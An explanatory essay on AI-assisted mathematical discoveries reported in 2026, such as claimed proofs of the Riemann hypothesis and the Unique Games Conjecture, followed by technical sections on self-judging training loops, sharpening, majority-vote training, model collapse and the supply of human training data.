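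Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on the proof with an internal version of Claude from October 6 to November 16, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). In a statement quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he wanted to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting, that he chose the new setting for them, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. One obstacle was that Stepanov's earlier proof of a similar theorem relies on functions that equal zero many times over at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Claude proposed imitating this with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to $X$, it suggested a chain of length $\sqrt{X}$.

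*What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that Alpöge acknowledged he had not mastered some of the mathematics in the proof. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. The organisations that maintain Lean and its library checked it within a day and declared their "full confidence" in it, in a statement quoted in Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale* (2026).

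These results refute the knowledge ceiling for systems that begin with human data. Claude, Astra and Gemini all started by learning to predict text that people wrote, and nobody had these proofs. An independent mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, may have been close to proving one of these results. He had an unfinished 900-page draft of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. But his approach is completely different from the one Alpöge and Claude used.

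The results don't refute Silver and Sutton's narrower claim that imitation alone won't produce superhuman ability across many important tasks. Their proposed remedy, learning from experience, may have helped these models find the proofs.

### How new the ideas are

If the proofs only rearrange familiar steps, a model could have learned every step from people. Specialists have had only weeks to study the proofs, and their first impressions vary from proof to proof.

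Some proofs use old ideas. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP and VNP are different, which means that no formula-like procedure of reasonable size can compute the permanent of a matrix. The permanent looks much like the determinant but is far harder to calculate. On a first reading, Aaronson thought that both proofs shorten the computation in some highly nontrivial way and then finish with diagonalization, which constructs something that differs from every item on a list in at least one place. He calls diagonalization "the oldest trick in the book". Neither proof used Geometric Complexity Theory, a research programme developed for this kind of problem.

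Another case is a result in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, that improves the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in spaces with a thousand or more dimensions. A mathematician named Miller told Scientific American that the proof depends on an argument he and a collaborator had published in 2016, and that OpenAI's paper presented it as new, which he considers research misconduct. If he is right, the main step in proving this new theorem was already known.

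A discovery may also take more patience than insight. In July, Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about when certain functions made of polynomials can be reversed. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* quotes the mathematician Andrew Blumberg, who said this was exactly what he would expect AI to be able to do, since there are many polynomials and machines can check them more easily than people.

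The best evidence of a new idea is the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released in October. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) includes the impressions of Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards proving the conjecture for many years and read the proof the night it was released. She wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", different from both the long code and the short code already known to specialists. She also found the paper almost impossible to read without AI, and thought that there might still be a proof using a more natural code.

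The Riemann proof seems to fall in between. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao said that the problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since explained the central argument in 15 steps, which Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* summarises. The proof connects the primes to elliptic curves and theta functions in a surprising way, and it constructs objects that are highly divisible but also limited in size. Number theorists have long used the underlying principle. For example, a whole number that is divisible by $2^{100}$ and smaller than $2^{100}$ in absolute value has to be zero. The proof therefore fits Tao's description of a new connection better than that of a new type of mathematics, although a connection that nobody made in 167 years is still a significant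 discovery. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told the Hindustan Times, in *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, that the proof was "several orders of magnitude more shocking" than an important partial result that OpenAI had announced in October.

Tao, however, said, "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did," according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. That may soon change. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, his colleagues and Claude had cut the proof to 76,000 lines, and on December 2 the Berkeley mathematician Olga Holtz published a six-page account of its logic.

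### What the companies have disclosed

A proof like this could come from imitation, reinforcement learning, a long search when the model was run, or the people who chose the problem and guided the work. The companies have said a fair amount about the search and people's role, but very little about the imitation and reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's October release was the most informative. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that it contained 722 manuscripts on 372 families of results. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Most results came from one prompt to one agent, according to Dent (2026), *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, according to Root.cz's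 *OpenAI publikuje 722 článků týkajících se nevyřešených matematických problémů*. If each family corresponds to one problem, the model solved about 9% of them.

These numbers make it hard to attribute the results to brute-force search, because even three hours of trying proofs at random would not have produced them. The model must already have been good at choosing what to try, which it could have learned from human proofs, reinforcement learning or both.

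The October release doesn't describe how OpenAI trained the model. In September, the company said the model had solved more than 100 open problems in less than a month of training, but didn't explain what the training consisted of. OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck has said that the company's training methods are general and not specific to mathematics, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*. Imitation and reinforcement learning are both general methods, so his statement doesn't show which of them OpenAI used.

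The models' reasoning could provide clues, but the companies have published only part of it. OpenAI's August results include the model's reconstruction of how it found the proofs, but the reasoning behind that account remains unpublished, as the programmer Willison (2026) pointed out. Anthropic went further in *How the one-half result was found* (2026), a transcript of a Claude agent's three and a half hours of work on the zeros of the zeta function. Another copy of Claude had told the agent to develop a particular idea. The agent found that the idea didn't work, then got a different result from the same mathematical object by a route its instructions hadn't suggested. However, the transcript leaves out the agent's thinking, so it shows the change of direction but not where the new idea came from.

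The companies said more about training in 2025, when their models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI's researchers told Scientific American that they had used reinforcement learning and that letting the model think for hours brought surprising gains. Google DeepMind also used reinforcement learning and extra thinking time, and gave its model a curated set of good solutions to earlier problems, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language*. Reinforcement learning therefore probably contributed to the 2026 results too, but neither company has said how much.

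### How to divide the credit

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus attempted 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and solved nine. The full system combined the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro with AlphaProof, which had learned to prove theorems by reinforcement learning, and with a method that ranks and recombines proof sketches. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that a much simpler version, with only Gemini and error messages from Lean, could also prove all nine, though at a higher cost on the hardest ones. So the specialised prover wasn't essential for these nine. But this comparison can't separate the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning in Gemini's own training, and it covered only problems that the full system had already solved.

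In August, Alpöge reproduced half of OpenAI's ten results within 24 hours using Claude Fable, a model that was already public. In *Two critical updates re*, Marcus suggested that OpenAI's real advance might have been finding out which open problems a model can solve by searching and checking. This is plausible, though anyone who repeats a result has the advantage of knowing that the problem can be solved and whether the claim is true. The replication does show that those five results didn't depend on anything unique to OpenAI's training.

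A better test would extend the comparison between a base model and its trained version to these open problems, using Lean to check the proofs. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they could test one from the end of pretraining, one from the middle of reinforcement learning and the finished model. Each copy would get the same tools and the same number of tokens, then 10 and 100 times as many. The more tokens the pretrained copy needed to match the finished model, the more reinforcement learning would have contributed.

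A pretrained model may not stay on task for hours, so before the test it would need some fine-tuning on proofs written by people, not on traces from models trained by reinforcement learning. All the copies would have to predate the published solutions, or they might have memorised them. The test should also include problems that the finished model failed to solve, since it would otherwise favour that model. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, a single pass over OpenAI's 4,000 problems would take each copy about 12,000 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which a large developer could afford.

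Separating the human contribution from the AI's is easier. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* describes how the mathematician Johannes Schmitt labelled every paragraph of a paper as human or AI-written and linked to the prompts and transcripts. An advisory group of mathematicians has asked companies to disclose the model, prompts and computation behind each result. The companies could also disclose the score of each saved copy of the model without revealing how they trained it.

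## Can a model keep improving by judging its own work?

Most of the training described so far used an answer key, a proof checker or a person to decide which outputs were good. In a closed loop, the model makes that decision itself. Researchers often use "self-improvement" to cover more than closed loops. Yang and colleagues' survey, for example, includes systems with separate verifiers and teacher models, as long as nobody has to step in during training. Closed loops matter most here because, if they worked without limit, people would only have to get a model started.

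A model that judges its own work gets no new information, whereas an outside verifier that accepts one solution in eight gives it some. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that self-training can't create information that isn't already in the model. The model could still improve, because it may contain information that it can't easily use. For example, the rules of sudoku and a half-filled grid determine the solution, but finding it takes work. Training on its own judgments could help if the model judges answers better than it writes them. It could also teach the model to give immediately an answer that it would otherwise find only after many attempts.

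### Judging better than writing

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure the benefit of self-judging by the *generation–verification gap*. In the simplest case, this is the accuracy of the answers a model accepts minus the accuracy of all its answers. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability $p$, and accepts a fraction $a$ of its correct answers and a fraction $b$ of its wrong ones. The accuracy of the accepted answers is

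$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

With $p = 0.6$, $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.4$, this comes to 75%, so the gap is 15 percentage points. Judging multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $a/b$, which is 2 here. A model that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has no gap, however strict it is.

Song and colleagues measured the gap in accuracy between all of a model's answers and the ones it accepted when checking its own work. They tested base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, using 128 answers to each question. On small sudoku puzzles, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 8.8% of puzzles, but about 26% of the answers it accepted were right. Checking a sudoku grid looks easy, yet Qwen models of up to 7 billion parameters gained nothing from it. On trivia questions, every Qwen model gained less than one point. To check an answer about who wrote a book, a model needs the same fact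 it needs to answer the question.

The smallest models had almost no gap on maths problems either. With some judging prompts, models pretrained with more computation achieved a steadily larger share of the possible improvement by judging their own work. So a closed loop should work better for larger models.

But repeating the process brought little further improvement. Song and colleagues had Qwen models of 7 to 72 billion parameters judge their own solutions to the school maths problems of Cobbe and colleagues, train on the ones they accepted, and repeat. The gap shrank to almost nothing within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every model size. Part of the two smaller models' early improvement came from putting answers in the required format. Pass@k also fell for large $k$, so the models were losing some of the correct answers they produced only rarely.

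Real judges repeat their mistakes, which limits how far a model can improve by judging its own work. If the judge's mistakes were random and independent in each round, the odds in the example would keep doubling, and accuracy would rise from 60% to 75%, 86% and 92%. But if a model accepts a neat but wrong solution 90% of the time and a clumsy correct one 80% of the time, each round increases the odds of the wrong one. With a fixed judge, the model ends up giving whichever of its answers the judge accepts most often, and further rounds have no effect.

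### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues use the model's own log-probability for a complete response as the reward, so the loop doesn't need a separate judging step. They call this *sharpening* because training concentrates probability on the responses that were already most likely.

Judging its own responses can improve a model because it writes one token at a time and may miss the response it considers most likely overall. Suppose a model starts a solution with "Let" 60% of the time and with "Since" 40% of the time. After "Let", it splits its probability equally among three continuations, so each of those solutions has a probability of 20%. After "Since", it continues the same way 90% of the time, so that solution has a probability of 36%. Always choosing the most likely next token leads to "Let", but the most likely complete solution starts with "Since". Low-temperature sampling can make the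 same mistake. Sampling many complete solutions and comparing their probabilities avoids it, and training can then teach the model to give the most likely solution straight away.

In Huang and colleagues' experiments on seven models and six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 responses often gave better results than choosing the most likely token at each step. The method works only if the model's most probable response is among the samples, and the lower that response's probability, the more samples are needed. Huang and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, no method that only samples and scores responses can avoid this need for more samples, though training methods that explore more actively can sometimes do better.

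The end point follows from the formula for reinforcement learning with a drift penalty, in which the trained model's probabilities are proportional to $\pi_0\, e^{r/\beta}$. If the reward $r$ is $\log \pi_0$, then

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%. For a question with three possible answers, this gives:

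| Round | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 46.4% | 35.5% | 18.1% |
| 2 | 57.5% | 33.7% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 73.2% | 25.1% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 89.4% | 10.6% | under 0.1% |

Squaring never changes the order of the probabilities, so A remains the most likely answer and its probability approaches 100%. If A is right, the model goes from answering this question correctly 40% of the time to almost always doing so. If B is right, its accuracy has fallen from 35% to 11% and continues toward zero. Over many questions, accuracy settles at the share of questions for which the model's most likely answer was right at the start.

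This argument covers only the questions the model trains on. Training on easy questions might change the model's most likely answers to harder ones, so only experiments can show how much it can improve on new problems by judging its own work.

### Training on the majority vote

A popular kind of closed loop uses a vote instead of an answer key. The model answers each question many times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one.

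Like low-temperature sampling, a vote removes scattered mistakes but makes shared ones more frequent, and training on the result reinforces them. Suppose four of eight attempts give the same wrong answer, three give the right answer, and one gives something else. The four matching attempts get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. Under GRPO, the method used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the advantages are +1 for each matching attempt and −1 for each of the others. Training therefore pushes the model away from each of the three correct solutions as strongly as from the stray one, and the wrong answer will probably win the next vote by a larger margin.

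Voting still works well when the model is usually right. In *SARL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on old AIME problems and tested it on four sets of maths problems. Its average score rose from 64.5% to 71.1% with voting and to 71.7% with the true answers. On the hardest set, the 2025 AIME, it rose from 31.7% to 42.9% with voting and to 46.7% with the true answers. The gap between voting and the true answers on that set is 9 of 240 attempts, so it could be chance.

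The true answers may not have taught this model much, however. Wang and colleagues' own method rewards the model for the structure of its reasoning, whether or not the answer is right, and it averaged 72.2%. Qwen's developers had already trained the model to reason at length, and all these rewards may have brought out much the same ability. Voting also works only for questions with a single definite answer, so it doesn't help with essays or plans.

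### A closed loop compared with true labels

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, tested how nearly a closed loop can match training with correct labels. They used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. For example, Ana says that Ben is a knave, and Ben says that he and Ana are the same kind. If Ana were a knave, Ben would be a knight making a false statement, which is impossible. So Ana is a knight and Ben is a knave. Adding people makes the puzzles harder.

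Qi and colleagues trained the models on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with two to eight. The model wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and judged each solution 16 times. The researchers accepted or rejected a solution if at least 60% of its judgements agreed that it was right or wrong, and they also tried other thresholds. They then paired accepted solutions with rejected ones and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. In a second version, the model criticised and revised its rejected solutions, and each pair was a rejected solution and its accepted revision.

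The table shows average accuracy after one round, using the best threshold for the Gemma models:

| Model | Before training | Self-judging | Self-judging with revision | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 17.3% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 30.6% |

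For the 12-billion-parameter model, the closed loop was almost as good as true labels, and the difference is within the variation between test runs. The Qwen model got only about a sixth as much benefit from the closed loop as from true labels, even though it is larger than the 4-billion-parameter Gemma, so size alone doesn't determine how well a closed loop works.

More rounds of self-judging helped the 4-billion-parameter model, but by less each time. It scored 40.7% after one round, 43.3% after two and 44.1% after three. Its best self-judging score was 44.8%, when the second round used puzzles with four or five people. With true labels, the same two stages raised its score to 53.3%. The second round of labels added 6.7 points for this model, so the 12-billion-parameter model might also have improved further with more labels. Its near-tie may therefore overstate how well self-judging compares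 with true labels.

True labels were most useful in the second stage. When the 4-billion-parameter model judged its own work in the first stage and trained on true labels in the second, it also reached 53.3%. With the order reversed, it reached at most 48.0%. So self-judging could replace true labels for the easy puzzles but not for the harder ones.

The models' mistakes as judges help explain these results. Given 50 correct and 50 wrong solutions, the 4-billion-parameter model accepted 26 of the correct ones and 21 of the wrong ones, so its acceptance multiplied the odds that a solution was correct by only about 1.2. After one round of training, it accepted 31 and 9, which raised that factor to 3.4. A model's judgement can therefore improve along with its answers, which the argument about a fixed judge leaves out. Before training, the smallest model accepted 16 correct solutions and 15 wrong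 ones, so its judgements were almost useless. The models also made mistakes when revising. One revision step corrected 27 of 100 solutions by the 4-billion-parameter model but spoiled 12 that had been right.

Qi and colleagues conclude that the closed loop mostly sharpens a model. Over three rounds, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a single attempt rose by 13 points, but its pass@32, the share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts, barely changed, from 78.0% to 78.8%. The model had become better at giving solutions it could already find, but the improvement still carried over to harder puzzles. Accuracy on puzzles with six to eight people rose from 10.3% to about 20%, although the model had practised only on those with two or three.

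The gains were smaller on ordinary reasoning problems, whose solutions are harder to judge. After training on 20,000 self-judged samples, the same model's score rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH-500 and stayed level on the school maths problems. Doubling the samples brought little further improvement and lowered two of the test scores. All these models are small by the standards of 2026, and larger ones may judge their own work much better.

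### Models that also set the questions

A closed loop can also supply its own questions. In R-Zero, one copy of a model, the challenger, writes questions for another copy, the solver. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes R-Zero as the first self-play method in which the model generates both questions and answers without external grounding. Absolute Zero, by contrast, runs its problems as Python programs. According to *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit* (2026), R-Zero keeps only questions that the solver gets right at a rate within a fixed range. Like Absolute Zero's reward, this rules out questions that the solver always or never gets right.

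But R-Zero has no answer key, so it counts an answer as right if it matches the solver's most common answer. Suppose the solver gives the same answer to a question in half its attempts. That answer could be correct or a repeated mistake, and R-Zero has no way to distinguish the two. As the challenger writes harder questions, repeated mistakes should become more common, and R-Zero should start training the solver on wrong answers. Its progress should therefore level off at the difficulty where the solver's most common answer stops being reliable.

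Other researchers have reintroduced guidance from outside the model. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* presents a successor to R-Zero that gives the challenger a few examples written by people and mixes human questions of medium difficulty into the training. *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit* uses a program to check the answers. *J-Zero* (2026) instead adds a judge alongside the challenger and the solver.

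How high closed loops seem to level off also depends on the comparison. Intuitor, which rewards a model for being confident in its answers, brought a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model to 75% on MATH-500 and 87.3% on the school maths problems. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of that model scores 73.5% and 90.2%, according to Qi and colleagues, so the loop caught up with ordinary post-training on MATH-500 but not on the school maths problems.

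### Model collapse

If each new model trains on the previous model's outputs without choosing among them, information can be lost with every generation. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this *model collapse*. Rare events disappear first, and eventually the outputs vary little and barely resemble the original data.

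A bell curve is enough to show it. Draw 100 numbers from a bell curve with variance 1, fit a new bell curve to them, draw 100 numbers from that, and repeat. The fit that makes the sample most probable has a variance equal to the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. That mean always lies a little closer to the sample than the true mean does, so the expected variance is slightly too small:

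$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_{t+1}^2] = \frac{99}{100}\,\sigma_t^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\sigma_{100}^2] = 0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

The expected variance falls by 1% a generation, to 37% of its starting value after 100 generations. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when estimating the variance removes this bias, but Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still shrinks to zero in the long run. A 10% increase followed by a 10% decrease leaves a quantity 1% smaller, so random ups and downs gradually reduce it. The average variance across runs stays at 1 only because the variance becomes very large in a few of them.

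Rare events can vanish much sooner. An event with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing among 100 samples. If it doesn't appear, a model that estimates probabilities by counting gives it a probability of zero, and no later generation can recover it.

Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text, had it rewrite the whole training set, trained the next generation on the result, and repeated this several times. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, performance got only slightly worse. They generated the text with beam search, which favours likely continuations, so this may have contributed to the loss of variety.

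### Keeping real data

The usual objection to these results is that developers don't throw away their old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained series of small language models on simple children's stories. Loss on held-out stories rose with every generation when each model's stories replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to the old ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the fixed outside data that protected the models didn't have to come from people.

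Their analysis of a simple linear model shows why. If new data replace old, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total after $n$ generations is $n$ times the first. If the data accumulate, generation $i$ adds only $1/i^2$ as much, because it is a shrinking part of the whole, and

$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \cdots = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

The total error therefore never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's. Generating ever larger datasets without keeping the original data only slows the error's growth. Generation $i$ then adds $1/i$ of the first generation's error, so the total reaches about 5.2 times that error after 100 generations and keeps growing without limit.

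Accumulation doesn't prevent degradation in every kind of model. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments with pictures of faces, error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, accumulation can prevent collapse even as the real data's share of the total approaches zero. Without those assumptions, collapse can be arbitrarily fast.

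Another remedy is to filter the generated data with a verifier. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses this for linear regression and finds that even a biased verifier can improve a model in the short term. Whether it does depends on how much data is generated and how biased and selective the verifier is.

### One real data point

*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) studies exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve and the biased coin. It proves that a model in this class always collapses if it trains only on its own samples by maximum likelihood, the principle behind the imitation loss. But adding a single outside data point in each round can prevent collapse, no matter how many of its own samples the model uses. A later version of the paper, published in *Physical Review Letters* in May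 2026, made news because preventing collapse seemed to require almost no real data.

If a model of a coin trains only on its own simulated flips, its estimate of the chance of heads drifts at random until it reaches 0% or 100% and stays there. Adding one real flip per round keeps the estimate from getting stuck, because a real tail will eventually appear even after the estimate has reached 100%.

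A single real data point per round can prevent collapse in the strict sense without making the estimate accurate. For a fair coin and one real flip per round, Jangjoo and colleagues' formula implies that, in the long run, the estimate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. With 50 real flips per round, it would usually stay within ten percentage points of the true 50%.

They acknowledge that large neural networks work in a very different regime from the one they analysed. In the Live Science article *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves*, Roudi said the next step is to test the idea on larger and more complex models. The article also notes that collapse hasn't occurred in any deployed AI system.

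The experiments with small language models support the advice to keep real data, but not the claim that one example is enough. A language model has to retain millions of facts and ways of writing, while a coin has only one unknown quantity. A real sentence about church towers would probably do little to preserve what a model has learned about jackrabbits. Jangjoo and colleagues also found that, without outside data, variety shrinks faster in models with more parameters.

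## How much human data is still needed?

Developers who keep their human text can largely avoid model collapse. But each generation of models has needed more text than the last, and the supply of human text is limited. Whether that limit matters depends on how much usable text is left and whether a capable system needs human examples at all.

### How much text there is

The best-known estimate of the supply of public human text comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, put the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They were 80% confident that, if trends continued, models would first use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

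The estimate starts from the number of web pages. Villalobos and colleagues reckoned that Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, that the average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and that a token takes up about 4 bytes. These central values give

$$\frac{250 \times 10^9 \times 7{,}000}{4} \approx 440 \text{ trillion tokens}$$

All three numbers are uncertain. A simulation that varied them together gave a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Earlier filtering experiments suggested that only 10% to 40% of this text was good enough to be worth training on. The researchers then scaled up what remained by a factor of up to 5, because a model can learn from the same text more than once. Keeping a fifth of the 510 trillion and counting it three times gives about 300 trillion. So the effective stock may contain only about 100 trillion different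 tokens, and it already includes much of the benefit of repeating them.

Training sets had grown about 2.4-fold a year, and the largest had reached about 10 trillion tokens by 2024. At that rate, the largest would reach 300 trillion around 2028.

Demand could also grow more slowly. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $C = 6ND$ arithmetic operations, and a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computation is to use about 20 tokens per parameter. Together these give

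$$D \approx \sqrt{\tfrac{20}{6}\,C} \approx 1.8\sqrt{C}$$

so four times the computation calls for only twice the text. But developers often use more text than the rule recommends, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that the stock would last until 2027 if developers overtrained their models by a factor of 5, and only until 2025 if they did so by a factor of 100.

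An earlier version of the forecast, from 2022, had high-quality text running out by 2024. Researchers then found that models tolerate repetition and that carefully filtered web pages are better training data than collections of books and scientific papers. The second finding raised the estimated stock of good text fivefold. Together, the findings moved the date by four years, so it is a rough guide at best.

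If the trend has continued, the largest training sets should hold about 90 trillion tokens by the end of 2026. Published sizes are smaller. Alibaba reported about 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3 in 2025, including some synthetic text, and the Olmo 3 models used up to 5.9 trillion. The leading American companies rarely publish this number, so outsiders can't tell how close they are to the limit. According to Zvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI published in November 2026 how its pretraining perplexity has improved over time. That is some evidence that pretraining hasn't stalled, but larger models and better methods can lower perplexity, as can more text.

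The estimate also leaves out a lot of human data. Villalobos and colleagues put the whole web, including pages that search engines don't index, at about 3,100 trillion tokens. Counting each image or second of video as 30 tokens, they estimated that the web's images would add another 300 trillion and its video 1,350 trillion. They doubted that developers would use private messages on a large scale, because these raise legal problems and belong to competing companies.

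### Making the text go further

The simplest way to get more out of a fixed amount of text is to train on it repeatedly. According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that about four passes over the same text are nearly as good as four times as much new text. Further passes help noticeably until about the 16th, and the gains end at about 40.

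*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) describes the simplest formula for this. Each pass over $n$ tokens is worth a fraction $\delta$ of the pass before, so $k$ passes are worth

$$n\,(1 + \delta + \dots + \delta^{k-1}) = n\,\frac{1-\delta^k}{1-\delta}$$

new tokens. A value of $\delta = 0.94$ roughly matches the experiments:

| Passes over the same text | Equivalent amount of new text |
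|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 times the original |
| 16 | 10.5 times |
| 40 | 15.3 times |
| Unlimited | 16.7 times |

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) also finds a limit to what repeated passes over the same data can achieve. The simple formula doesn't allow for the fact that too many passes make the model worse. Its loss on new text eventually rises because it starts to memorise its training set. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* reports this rise in both pretraining and fine-tuning. Muennighoff and colleagues excluded most runs that showed it when they fitted their law.

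Better training methods can push that point back. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) note that the computation used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while web text grows by only 3%. So they asked how good a model could get from a fixed 200 million tokens with unlimited computation. With the usual settings, more passes over the data and more parameters both stopped helping, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

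Most of the problem was weak regularisation. Developers usually add a small penalty, called weight decay, that pulls the parameters towards zero and so discourages memorising. Kim and colleagues found that the best penalty for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With it, bigger models were always better, and the loss followed

$$\mathcal{L}(N) = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43$$

where $N$ is in billions of parameters. The formula gives 3.60 for a model with 300 million parameters and 3.47 for one with 1.4 billion, and no single model could get below 3.43. But three separately trained models with 300 million parameters each, with their predictions averaged, did better than that limit. One possible reason is that each model picks up on different patterns in the same text.

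Kim and colleagues estimated that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match a combination of larger and more numerous models. The combined models would take a lot of computation to run, but a single 300-million-parameter model trained to imitate eight others kept 83% of the benefit. The methods also worked when the researchers continued training an existing model on mathematical text. With 4 billion tokens, the methods did better than the ordinary method did with all 73 billion.

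The main estimate was extrapolated to unlimited computation from experiments on about a millionth of the text on the web. Kim and colleagues expect the advantage to persist with more text. Even if it does, a fivefold saving in text would offset only about two years of growth if training sets grow 2.4-fold a year.

Language models can also write new training text from existing text. Zitong Yang's Stanford dissertation, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), describes two ways to do this, the first of which is for small, specialised collections. A model trained on a fact only once, in one wording, often can't use it later. So a language model picks out the people, places and ideas in a document and writes new passages about how they relate to one another. GPT-4 produced about 455 million tokens this way from about 1.3 million tokens of books and articles. Training on the new text raised the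 accuracy of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 39% to about 56% on multiple-choice questions about the originals, which it answered without looking at them. Training on the originals alone didn't help.

GPT-4 was much stronger than the model it was teaching, so this doesn't show that a model can get more out of its own data. Yang's second method, *synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, uses no outside model. It finds pairs of similar documents in the pretraining text and trains the model to write one when given the other. The model then writes new documents based on existing ones, and pretraining uses both the new and the existing documents. In tests with a 3-billion-parameter model, this worked better than repeating the original text with the same amount of computation. It also gave a significant part of the improvement that 20 times as much real text would have brought.

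The generated documents train the model on connections between documents, which ordinary pretraining mostly ignores because it predicts each document separately. For instance, two articles about the same bridge might describe its design from an engineer's and a historian's point of view. To turn one into the other, a model has to learn what they have in common. This makes better use of what people have written, which eases the limit on data supply, but it adds no new observations of the world and so can't provide facts that nobody wrote down.

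### What developers pay people for

The web contains plenty of text but few examples of work such as an accountant going through a client's files. Developers have to commission such material for post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Epoch AI cites the time needed to design and collect this data as one reason OpenAI couldn't simply do much more post-training on its large GPT-4.5 model.

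Paid experts can supply different kinds of data. A tax adviser could write a model answer to a client's question, which is a demonstration. The adviser could instead write a *rubric*, a list of what earns or loses marks in an answer, such as naming the right exemption or missing a deadline. Or the adviser could set up a task, with the client's documents and a program that checks the finished tax return.

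A demonstration gives the model one answer to copy, while a rubric or a task can be used to score thousands of different attempts. The person who writes the rubric or task also doesn't have to outperform the model, so long as the rubric or the task's check is sound. Developers therefore have good reason to spend more on tasks and less on demonstrations as their models improve.

Reported spending was already large in 2025. Reuters reported that Surge AI, one of the biggest suppliers of human-labelled data, had earned more than $1 billion in 2024. The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on reinforcement learning environments. If people have to build each environment, the limit is now the supply of tasks rather than the supply of text, although models can now write some of those tasks too.

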